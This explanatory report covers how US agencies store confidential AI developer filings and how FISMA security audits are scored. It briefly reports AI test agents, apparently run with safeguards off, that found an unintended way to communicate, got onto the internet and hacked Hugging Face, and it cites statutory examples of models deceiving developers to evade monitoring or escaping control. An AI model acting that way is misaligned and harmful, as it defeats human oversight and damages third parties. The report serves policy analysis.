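# Audits of how government agencies protect confidential AI filings

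## What AI companies file in confidence, and who audits the agencies that keep it

Companies that develop advanced AI models give governments information that they do not publish. They send reports and risk summaries that assess what their models might do, as well as incident notices, and some let officials work with a model before its release. Any such non-public information, including access to a model, is a confidential AI filing. A filing can show a regulator, or anyone who steals it, how a model helped testers break into a network. The agency that keeps the filing may also be easier to steal from than the company that wrote it.

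*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, raises a concern about the newest federal program that malicious actors may target federal systems if sensitive details about models accumulate there.

Independent auditors examine the information security of US federal agencies each year. Few have looked specifically at AI filings, so it is hard to tell directly whether audits can prevent leaks from an agency. Most of the evidence comes from agencies that hold other secrets, such as personnel records or companies' unpublished financial news, and any conclusions about AI filings have to be inferred from those cases.

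### State filings in California and New York

The clearest duties to file are in state law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's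 control.

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that internal use matters because developers often run stronger models in-house than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A risk summary of such a system describes something outsiders have never seen.

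SB 53 also requires incident reports, and this requirement covers smaller frontier developers too. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Examples include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be brief, so how much a thief could learn from it depends largely on how much the company chose to write. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of a model played a part.

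California exempts these filings from its Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by request. The legislature's stated reason was that the contents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The state also requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to protect the internal-use reports from unauthorized access and to show them only to staff with a specific need to know. Protection against intruders depends on these precautions, but SB 53 sets no technical standard for them and assigns nobody to check them. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to large developers that fail to file, but not to the office if it loses the filings.

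The office or the attorney general may share incident reports, and reports from whistleblowers at the companies, with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. This requirement restrains sharing, but it leaves each receiving agency to secure its own network.

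New York's law is similar to California's but is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under the rules in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), large developers will send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, as in California, and will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The confidentiality terms are a little looser than California's. New York requires "all reasonable precautions" rather than all necessary ones, and it gives access to staff "authorized to know" rather than only to those with a specific need. It also lets the receiving office forward the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and the office may weigh the security risks first but does not have to. The sharing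 clause in California's SB 53 does not mention these summaries. Whatever the New York office forwards stays exempt from the state's own public-records law.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a separate registration naming its main owners and three contact people before it operates a frontier model in the state. The office will publish the list of developers but withhold the contact details, which is sensible because an attacker could use those names to write a convincing fake email.

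In New York, these filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The office is too new to have a record for an auditor to judge, although its parent department has handled banks' confidential papers for years.

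Agencies will probably receive more filings. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would give New York's regulators more power to examine how companies develop models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Narayan wants states to exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already share. A single well-built platform may be safer than email attachments, but anyone who broke into it would get several states' reports at once.

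### Federal filings, past and present

On paper, the federal government once required developers of the most powerful AI models to file reports. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial mobilization. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and hand over the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Under the act, officials who willfully disclosed information that a company had asked them to keep confidential could face a fine or prison.

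In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have notified the bureau of large training runs and answered its questions within 30 days. The bureau asked for public comment on how it should collect and store the answers, which suggests that it saw the risk in holding them. Auditors have since simulated an attack on the bureau's systems and commented on its defenses. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day, the Congressional Research Service notes, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which rescinded the Biden order that the rule was written to carry out.

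Its replacement is voluntary. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that passes a threshold set by the NSA's director counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline.

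The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The inclusion of insider risk is welcome, since neither state law names it. But the order does not specify any of these requirements, and its closing section gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer whose secrets got out would have to look for a remedy in its own agreement with the government or in older laws. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from public requests. Both laws deal with officials who hand information over, not with the security of the servers that store it.

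Companies that take part may also have to provide information as well as access. The Congressional Research Service expects them to face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Companies can decline, and the order rules out any reading that would authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. But the Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so a developer might not feel entirely free to decline.

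The order also sets up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury Department with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release.

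The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) does not add to these filings. Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. Under its terms, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The reports go to that committee, not to an agency, and the accord creates no new legal requirement.

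In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors will examine the companies, not how government offices store their files. Their reports would become confidential AI filings only if a later law required companies to submit them. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

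Bills in Congress could again require AI companies to file information with the federal government. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that covers security testing. If a federal incident-reporting rule is equivalent to California's, the state may let developers comply with that rule instead, and they would not have to send the report to the state. New York would also accept the federal rule but would still require a copy, so both governments would have to protect the same document.

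### What a thief would gain

The harm from a breach depends on what the filing contains, and a single filing may contain several kinds of secret.

Trade secrets are the most familiar kind of confidential filing. An account of how a company trained a model, or of the data it used, could save a rival months of work. A leak mainly harms the company and can't be undone, though the information loses value as newer models replace the old one. Agencies have long experience with this type of secret, from drug formulas to merger plans, and most of the law on confidential filings was written with such secrets in mind.

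Unpatched weaknesses are more urgent. A filing might describe a gap in a developer's monitoring, a way to defeat a model's safeguards, or an unfixed flaw that a model has found in widely used software. The clearinghouse exists to handle these software flaws. If a filing about one is stolen, the harm spreads beyond the company to everyone who runs the software, and it is worst in the days before the flaw is fixed. An agency can limit this damage by warning those affected, but only if it discovers the breach quickly.

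Findings about dangerous capabilities pose a different risk, because no patch can undo them and they stay useful for as long as the model exists. If a summary records that an unreleased model gives useful help with a pathogen, a hostile group could learn from it which model is worth stealing, and perhaps which line of questioning got results, even though the summary does not contain the help itself. A one-page summary of the sort SB 53 requires reveals far less than the full test transcripts behind it.

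Access to the model is the worst thing to lose, because an intruder who takes over an official's account can use the model directly. During the 30-day window under Executive Order 14409, the government may be one of very few outsiders with access, and the order gives it access to the models that are best at hacking. The risk depends on how that access is set up. If the model stays on the developer's computers and officials connect to it remotely, the developer can monitor the traffic and cut it off. If the agency holds the weights, a thief can copy them and keep them permanently. The order uses only the word "access", so the framework and individual agreements determine which arrangement applies.

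### Leaks, thefts and espionage

Losses of secrets differ in who acts and why, though people often call them all "leaks". In a leak, strictly speaking, someone with lawful access lets the information out, either on purpose, as when an official passes a document to a reporter, or by mistake, as when a clerk emails it to the wrong address. In a criminal theft, someone takes the information without permission for gain, perhaps to trade on it or to demand a ransom. In espionage, someone takes it for a foreign government. US law makes roughly the same distinctions. One statute punishes breaking into computers, and others punish the theft of trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign state.

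The distinction between leaks, ordinary criminals and foreign intelligence services matters to an auditor because different defenses work against each. Need-to-know rules and records of who opened which file help against leaks. Prompt patching and strong login checks stop many ordinary criminals, who tend to move on to an easier victim. A foreign intelligence service is more patient. It may get in through a contractor, copy files slowly and leave no ransom note, so the agency learns of the loss only if its monitoring is good. An agency could do well against one of these threats and badly against another, which a single verdict on its security would hide.

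### The auditors and their powers

An inspector general (IG) is an independent official inside a federal agency who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created most of these posts. An IG has a legal right to the agency's records, can subpoena documents from outsiders, and employs auditors or hires an accounting firm to do the technical work. An IG's independence is limited because the president can dismiss many of them, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

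The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies from outside, on behalf of Congress, usually because a committee requests a review or a law requires one. Its head serves a 15-year term. Unlike an inspector general, who knows one agency well, GAO can compare many agencies and trace problems that span several of them. It has listed information security as a high-risk government problem since 1997.

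The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2002 under a slightly different name and revised in 2014, requires each agency to run a security program for its information and systems, including systems that contractors operate for it. Each year the agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor if it has none, must evaluate that program independently. Evaluators now rate these programs on a common scale of five maturity levels. FISMA has separate evaluation rules for national security systems, which handle intelligence, military or classified work.

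These evaluations often use two terms, "authorization" and "material weakness." An authorization is a senior official's formal decision to let a computer system operate. Assessors first test the system's protections and record the weaknesses they find, and the official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. A signed authorization therefore shows that an official considered the risk and accepted it, but not that the system is safe. "Material weakness" comes from financial auditing. It means a control failure, or a combination of smaller ones, that auditors consider serious enough to need the attention of the agency's leadership.

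The table sets out who would audit the main keepers of AI filings.

| Keeper | What it receives | Who can audit its security |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | State Auditor; assessors working under the state's Department of Technology |
| New York Department of Financial Services (from January 2027) | The same, plus ownership and contact details | State Comptroller |
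| NSA, with partner agencies | Access to covered frontier models; results of classified tests | NSA's own IG, with separate rules for national security systems; the partners' IGs |
| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Software flaws, through the clearinghouse | Treasury's IG, under FISMA; the partners' IGs |
| NIST | Models before and after release, by agreement | Commerce Department's IG, under FISMA |

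The yearly federal evaluation under FISMA covers federal agencies, not the state offices that receive the compulsory filings. California and New York have auditors who can examine those offices, but neither SB 53 nor New York's reporting section requires them to examine the AI files. Federal oversight is also divided. A model or a software flaw that passes between the NSA, Treasury and CISA falls under at least three inspectors general, and each evaluates an agency's whole security program, in which a new AI system may be one small part. GAO could audit the handling across all three agencies if Congress asked it to.

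An inspector general (IG) can examine a system, recommend repairs and publish the findings, usually without details that would help an attacker. The agency replies that it agrees or disagrees and, if it agrees, sets a date for the work. The IG then tracks the recommendations and tells Congress twice a year which ones remain open. An IG cannot order a repair, move money to pay for it or shut the system down, because the law keeps IGs out of running programs so that they never have to audit their own decisions. Orders must come from the agency's head or, for civilian systems, from CISA, which can issue binding directives. An agency can therefore know for years where its files are exposed and not fix the problem.

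## How a yearly security evaluation is carried out and scored

In the yearly FISMA evaluation, evaluators answer a common list of questions and combine the answers into a single rating, from 1 to 5, for an agency's whole security program. The rating is a poor guide for a company that wants to know about the one computer system holding its confidential filing, because of how evaluators choose what to examine and how they combine their findings.

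The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, is a useful example because it holds many companies' unpublished information. Its office of inspector general (OIG) released its findings for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, in *Fiscal Year 2025 Independent Evaluation* (2026).

### Announcing the work and choosing the systems

An evaluation starts with a memo. In *Fiscal Year 2025 FISMA Compliance Audit*, Ryan (2025) told the Commerce Department's chief information officer in April 2025 that auditors would begin immediately. They would first hold an "entrance conference" to discuss the scope, the schedule and the data they needed. Copies went to the chief information officers of NIST, which receives AI models for testing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which once planned to collect reports on such models. Scott (2026)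 sent a similar notice the following April, in *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation*.

Commerce's inspector general announced that its own office would conduct the 2025 audit. The inspectors general of the SEC and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, both hired the accounting firm Sikich. An inspector general who hires a firm still monitors its work, but the firm is responsible for the conclusions. FHFA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency’s Information Security Programs and Practices* (2026) states that the inspector general's office checked whether Sikich followed auditing standards and reached no conclusion of its own about the agency's security.

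FISMA calls for testing a "representative subset" of systems, as Ryan's memo put it, and evaluators often choose that subset by judgment rather than at random. Sikich chose 8 of the SEC's 123 systems, or about 7 percent, looking for systems that nobody had tested in the previous three years, that the SEC considered moderate-risk, and that held sensitive information. At FHFA it chose 4 of the agency's 47 systems: the main network and three that earlier audits had not tested. Brown & Company's *Independent Audit of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* (2026) covers only one system, the council's general support system.

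Choosing systems by judgment rather than at random lets evaluators keep returning to the main network, which makes sense because a weakness there can expose everything connected to it. But evaluators can't use a hand-picked sample to calculate how likely the other systems are to have the same faults. At eight systems a year, they would need more than 15 years to cover the SEC's list, even if they never repeated one. A new system may also miss the year's selection. Sikich worked from a March 2025 count of the SEC's systems, so a database that opened that summer would have had to wait for a later evaluation.

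### Documents, interviews and technical tests

Evaluators then ask for documents and interview the people who run the systems. At FHFA, Sikich collected the agency's security policies, its procedures for installing patches and responding to incidents, and system-generated lists of user accounts. For the SEC's eight systems, it reviewed the security assessments, the privacy program and account management.

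Much of the work is comparing written rules with what staff do. FHFA's rules require it to disable privileged accounts, which have administrator powers, after 35 days without use. Sikich found accounts on a cloud system that had stayed active although their owners had not logged in for a long time. The agency's yearly review of who needed access had missed them. This kind of check is valuable for an office holding AI filings because an intruder who takes over a forgotten account may go unnoticed.

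The evidence comes largely from the agency under evaluation. Sikich took its list of SEC systems from the SEC's compliance software, then tested the records partly by questioning the systems' owners. This can catch inconsistencies, but it may not catch something that is both missing from the software and overlooked by the owner.

An evaluation can also include tests in which someone tries to break into the agency's systems. CIGIE's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Metrics Evaluator's Guide* (2025), from the same inspectors general's council that Brown & Company audited, suggests them among several kinds of extra evidence. SEC OIG paid for a test attack from the internet and a fake-email test. At the National Archives, auditors tested the internal network during the 2026 evaluation, and NARA OIG's *Management Alert* separately reported the vulnerabilities they found.

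Evaluators sometimes lack the evidence to test every metric fully. The SEC received a rating even though Sikich could not fully test 7 of the 25 metrics. The information Sikich had requested was not available in time, apparently because of staff changes and altered contracts. CIGIE tells inspectors general to record such limits and explain how they affect the conclusion.

### The 25 metrics and the five levels

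The current questions, or IG metrics, appear in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) developed them with the inspectors general's council and other officials. They cover six functions:

- **Govern:** who answers for security risks, including risks from suppliers
- **Identify:** which systems, devices, software and data the agency has
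- **Protect:** secure settings, logins, data protection and staff training
- **Detect:** monitoring for weaknesses and signs of attack
- **Respond:** handling incidents
- **Recover:** restoring systems and data afterward

Twenty of the metrics are "core" questions, which evaluators answer every year. The other five are supplemental and cover the agency's security planning and leadership, its inventory of data, and its monitoring of devices and other equipment.

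The evaluator rates each metric at one of five maturity levels. CIGIE's guide describes what to look for at each level for metrics such as the inventory of devices.

| Level | What it means | What the evaluator might find for devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | Staff react to events without formal rules | No policy for keeping an inventory |
| 2, defined | Written rules exist, but staff do not follow them consistently | A policy on what to record and how to scan for devices |
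| 3, consistently implemented | Staff follow the rules, but the agency lacks good measures of the results | An inventory that matches the devices on the network |
| 4, managed and measurable | The agency measures the results and makes changes | Continuous monitoring of devices, with prompt removal of unauthorized ones |
| 5, optimized | The rules are routine, and the agency updates them as threats change | Automated tools that track each device throughout its life |

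OMB regards level 4 as effective security. Moving from level 3 to level 4 depends mainly on measurement, so an agency whose staff lock every door would stay at level 3 if nobody collected data on it.

OMB and the council had planned to reconsider the metrics for fiscal year 2026. In March 2026 they instead told evaluators to reuse the 2025 version, which predates California's SB 53 and Executive Order 14409. None of the questions deals specifically with AI filings.

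### From 25 answers to one rating

Evaluators average the core and supplemental metrics separately. In CISA's sample calculation, the five core metrics for the Identify function score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4, for an average of 3.6. The evaluator then averages the six function scores to get a figure for the whole program.

This arithmetic gives some questions much more weight than others. Protect has eight core metrics and Govern has only one, yet each function counts for a sixth of the core average. Lowering the Govern metric by one level reduces the overall figure by about 0.17, compared with about 0.02 for a Protect metric. The questions about logins and data protection are among those that affect the total least, even though they bear most directly on preventing the theft of files.

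Evaluators do not automatically round the average score, and they may override it. In CISA's example, the evaluator rates one function effective at 3.6 and another ineffective at 3.4. Inspectors general may consider the agency's mission and resources, other audits, past incidents and unfinished repairs. They may rate a program effective even below level 4 if they explain why.

An example is Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Evaluation Report* (2026). The council spends oil-spill penalties on restoring the coast, and its own equipment consists of laptops, with no servers. Its core metrics averaged 3.82, and three of its six functions scored below 4. The audit firm RMA Associates nevertheless rated the program at level 4 and called it effective, citing the simple setup and the close involvement of the council's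 information chief. The rating seems reasonable for an agency with so little equipment, but the instructions allow the same discretion at a large regulator. GAO has recommended that OMB improve the metrics, including by accounting for agency size, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

Evaluators can also use their discretion to give a lower rating. At FHFA, Sikich gave weight to earlier audits, including one that had found the agency's network poorly protected against internal threats. Sikich rated the program at level 2 overall, although two of the six functions had reached level 3.

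OMB and the council are also trying out a formula that gives more weight to eight "foundational" metrics. The score is (2F + R) / 3, where F is the average for those eight metrics and R is the average for the remaining core metrics. The foundational metrics include the inventories of systems and data, because an agency can't effectively monitor a system it doesn't know it has. The trial does not affect official ratings. If OMB adopted the formula, losing track of where copies of its filings are kept would probably lower an agency's score more than it does now.

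### Why the old checklist went

Before 2015, inspectors general mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agency had a program for handling incidents and whether that program included certain features. An agency with a practiced response team and one with only a written plan could both get a yes. The 2014 revision of the 2002 law also asked evaluators to assess effectiveness instead of compliance. The council introduced maturity levels for one subject in 2015 and extended them to the rest by 2017.

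The change shifted the focus from whether a safeguard existed to how well the agency used it. CISA's instructions now encourage evaluators to consider the practical effect of a weakness, not just the "mere presence or absence of controls". In 2026, for example, Sikich concluded that FHFA had complied with FISMA but that its security program was not effective.

The method of combining the levels has changed too. Evaluators used to give each subject its most common rating, as Treasury OIG's report explains, but since fiscal year 2023 they have averaged the ratings. A subject with ratings of 4, 4 and 1 would once have received a 4, and now averages 3. Low ratings therefore count for more than before, although high ratings elsewhere can still offset them.

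### Response, publication and follow-up

The agency receives a draft before the inspector general publishes the report. The SEC received its draft on January 15, 2026, and replied on February 18, accepting both new recommendations and saying that it had already carried out one of them. SEC OIG published the final report a week later. Sikich had begun its fieldwork a year earlier, and the period it evaluated had ended in May 2025, so the findings were almost nine months old at publication.

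Other evaluations take less time or much more. Brown & Company took about three months to examine one system. FHFA's evaluation ran from October 2025 to July 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general published its *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) more than nine months after the end of the fiscal year it covered.

Unlike the SEC, FHFA rejected all four of Sikich's recommendations. Sikich had found no current yearly security assessment for three of the four agency systems it sampled. FHFA replied that it monitored its systems continuously and had extended their authorizations while it reassessed them. Sikich answered that neither step replaces an independent check of whether the protections work, and it kept its recommendation on the assessments.

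The public version usually omits some information. SEC OIG blacked out the names of the eight sampled systems and details of a finding on data protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Audit of the FTC’s Information Security Program and Practices* (2025) also omits sensitive passages. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, disclosed even less. DoW OIG's *Management Advisory* (2026) appeared 19 months after the office announced its review and does not fully reflect the department's overall rating. Redaction keeps useful details from attackers, but it also prevents a company from knowing whether evaluators looked at the system holding its papers.

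In later years, evaluators check whether the agency has made the recommended fixes. The SEC closed nine old recommendations during fiscal year 2025 and left seven open. FHFA still had one open recommendation from its 2020 audit, which was to require a second proof of identity, beyond a password, for administrators' accounts on internal systems.

The number of open recommendations can understate an agency's security problems. CIGIE advises evaluators not to issue a recommendation for a weakness that the agency already knows about and is working to fix. They can instead mention it as an "opportunity for improvement", which the regular reports to Congress do not track. A closed recommendation also does not always mean that the weakness was fixed. FHFA closed one about software suppliers after OMB withdrew the requirement behind it.

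### An agency that passes with a weak filing system

Suppose an agency has 50 systems, and one of them is a small document store for AI companies' filings. On its own the store would deserve a 2. The agency has written rules on who may open the files and how to log their use, but the staff often ignore them. Evaluators sample five other systems and give the agency these invented ratings:

| Function | Core ratings | Core average | Supplemental ratings | Supplemental average |
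|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 4 | 4.00 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| Identify | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.20 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Protect | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.25 | None | – |
| Detect | 4, 4 | 4.00 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Respond | 4, 5 | 4.50 | None | – |
| Recover | 4, 4 | 4.00 | None | – |
| **Average of functions** | | **4.16** | | **4.33** |

The 25 ratings average 4.2, so the inspector general publishes a rating of level 4 and calls the program effective. That may be a fair judgment of the program, but nobody tested the document store, so its weaknesses did not affect the rating. A random draw would have given the store a one-in-ten chance of being selected. Its chance might be higher under criteria like those Sikich used at the SEC, which favor untested systems with confidential contents.

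Suppose the store is in the sample and the evaluators find its faults. They must use judgment to combine the results from five systems into one rating for each metric. If the faults affect four Protect metrics that would otherwise score 4, the evaluators might lower each to 3. The Protect average would drop to 3.75, but the overall core average would still be 4.08. If they lowered all four to 2, as though the whole agency were as careless as the store's staff, the core average would be 3.99, which is still higher than the Gulf Coast council's when it passed.

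In this second case the report would probably describe the faults and recommend repairs, which would help the companies more than a lower score would. But the public version might not name the system that holds their filings, so a company would learn more by asking the agency, in confidence, when evaluators last tested that system and what they found.

### What the method tests

People may take a good rating to mean that the agency has a security program, that its safeguards work, or that an intruder would fail.

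The evaluation is best at showing whether a security program exists, because evaluators can ask for and read policies, inventories and training records. An agency that lacks these will struggle to get past level 1 or 2.

It is harder to establish whether the safeguards work. Evaluators test this, as Sikich did with FHFA's unused accounts, but only for the safeguards and systems they select and only over a set period. Brown & Company called security effective "for the selected information system evaluated" and gave no opinion on the safeguards across all the council's systems taken together. Yet its report called the whole program effective.

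The metrics do not directly measure whether an intruder would get in. An evaluator can rate a program without anyone trying to break in, and when someone does try, the result is one piece of evidence among many. At the SEC, Sikich found no way in from the internet and still rated the program at level 3, which is not effective. The attack test was limited to one month and to rules that the SEC had agreed to, and Sikich did not try the passwords that nine employees had typed into its fake login page, though a real intruder would have.

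## What the ratings show across agencies, and whether they predict breaches

The SEC's "not effective" rating is the usual result for a large US agency. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that inspectors general rated only 5 of 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal year 2021 and 8 in 2022. No more than eight received that rating in any year from 2017 to 2022. The count leaves out the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, because it classifies its results.

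The rise from five to eight may be partly due to a change in the metrics. Evaluators assessed 57 metrics in 2021 but only the 20 core ones in 2022. Large agencies' ratings rose that year while small agencies' ratings fell, and CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) attributes both shifts to the change in metrics.

CIGIE's figures extend a year beyond GAO's and cover more than 80 agencies, most of them small. About 60 percent had an effective program, and that share changed little between 2020 and 2023. Small agencies did far better than large ones. CIGIE suggests that large departments struggle because they must get many separate bureaus to follow the same rules. This matters for AI filings because Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security (CISA's parent) are all large departments.

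GAO published the 2022 ratings for each of the five functions evaluators used at the time. The table compares those three departments with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Inspector general's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Not effective |
| Treasury | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
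| Homeland Security | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Effective |
| EPA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |

Treasury failed and the EPA passed, even though Treasury's ratings matched or exceeded the EPA's in every function. The rules allow inspectors general that discretion, but ranking the two agencies by verdict alone would put them in the wrong order.

GAO also collected the 23 agencies' self-reported figures for 2022. The agencies said they encrypted stored data on 79 percent of their systems, which is especially relevant to confidential filings because a thief who copies an unencrypted file can read it. They also said they required a second proof of identity on 85 percent of their systems and were running 259 of the 6,218 without an authorization.

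Some official scores are much higher. In OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Progress Report*, all 23 agencies scored at least 70, and 13 scored 80 or more. Those scores measure progress on specific safeguards a 2021 executive order called for, so an agency can score well even if its inspector general finds its wider program ineffective. More recently, however, Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services.

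### Results for fiscal years 2025 and 2026

The EPA has since passed more convincingly. EPA OIG rated the agency at level 4 overall for fiscal year 2025, as it had the year before, with 19 of the 25 metrics at that level. It still found weaknesses, including one in data loss prevention, the tools that detect and block sensitive files leaving a network. A company with secrets on file at the EPA would probably care more about that weakness than about most of the 19 metrics rated at level 4.

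HUD OIG rated the Department of Housing and Urban Development at level 3 for the same year. The department averaged 3.13 on core metrics and 2.67 on supplemental metrics, and the inspector general made 13 recommendations. NASA OIG's *Evaluation of NASA’s Information Security Program* (2025) rated NASA at level 3 as well.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Food and Drug Administration holds drug companies' trade secrets, failed for the sixth year in a row. The accounting firm Ernst & Young tested 25 systems, five in each of five divisions, for HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026). HHS scored level 3 overall on the core metrics, but only level 2 on control of logins and user access, and level 1 on the supplemental metrics. It rejected three of the firm's ten recommendations.

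Some of the HHS result may reflect missing evidence. Workforce cuts that began in March 2025 left the department unable to show that staff had carried out key security work on some of the sampled systems. Staff may have done the work, and the people who could prove it may have left.

The Small Business Administration earned the top rating, level 5, for responding to incidents but fell short of level 4 in the other nine areas, according to FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA’s information security program*. It did not consistently require a second proof of identity, even from administrators. An agency like this may respond well to the intrusions it notices but do too little to prevent them.

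Evaluations published later in 2026 had similar findings. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* that six of seven sampled systems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which is part of Treasury, had critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days. The IRS does not run Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, but its record is a reason to ask how quickly the clearinghouse's staff will patch their own systems.

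Auditors made 19 recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs, only two of which were new (Jamison, 2026, *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general found basic weaknesses in the bureau's understaffed security program. The bureau's information chief objected that the evaluation lacked context and overlooked "significant improvements" (Bracken, 2026, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*).

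### The Commerce Department

Commerce deserves the closest look because it contains both NIST, home of the government's AI testing center, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department scores badly on the IG metrics, which are based on NIST's own cybersecurity framework.

| Function | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Protect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
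| Detect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Respond | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Recover | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The 2021 figures come from GAO and the rest from Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025). The 2023 drop in the Identify and Respond ratings could partly reflect that year's switch to averaging the ratings. The switch can't explain the ratings for Protect and Detect, which stayed at level 2 throughout.

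FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* described an inspector general's finding, published in January 2022, that the department's security program had not matured in more than five years. Only 122 of its 256 systems had a consolidated plan for testing their protections. One bureau said it had skipped the planning because "it preferred to plan as it goes". The inspector general also found that 83 percent of the systems lacked updated safeguards that the department had told every bureau to adopt in 2019. The department disputed how the inspector general described some of the findings but accepted the recommendations.

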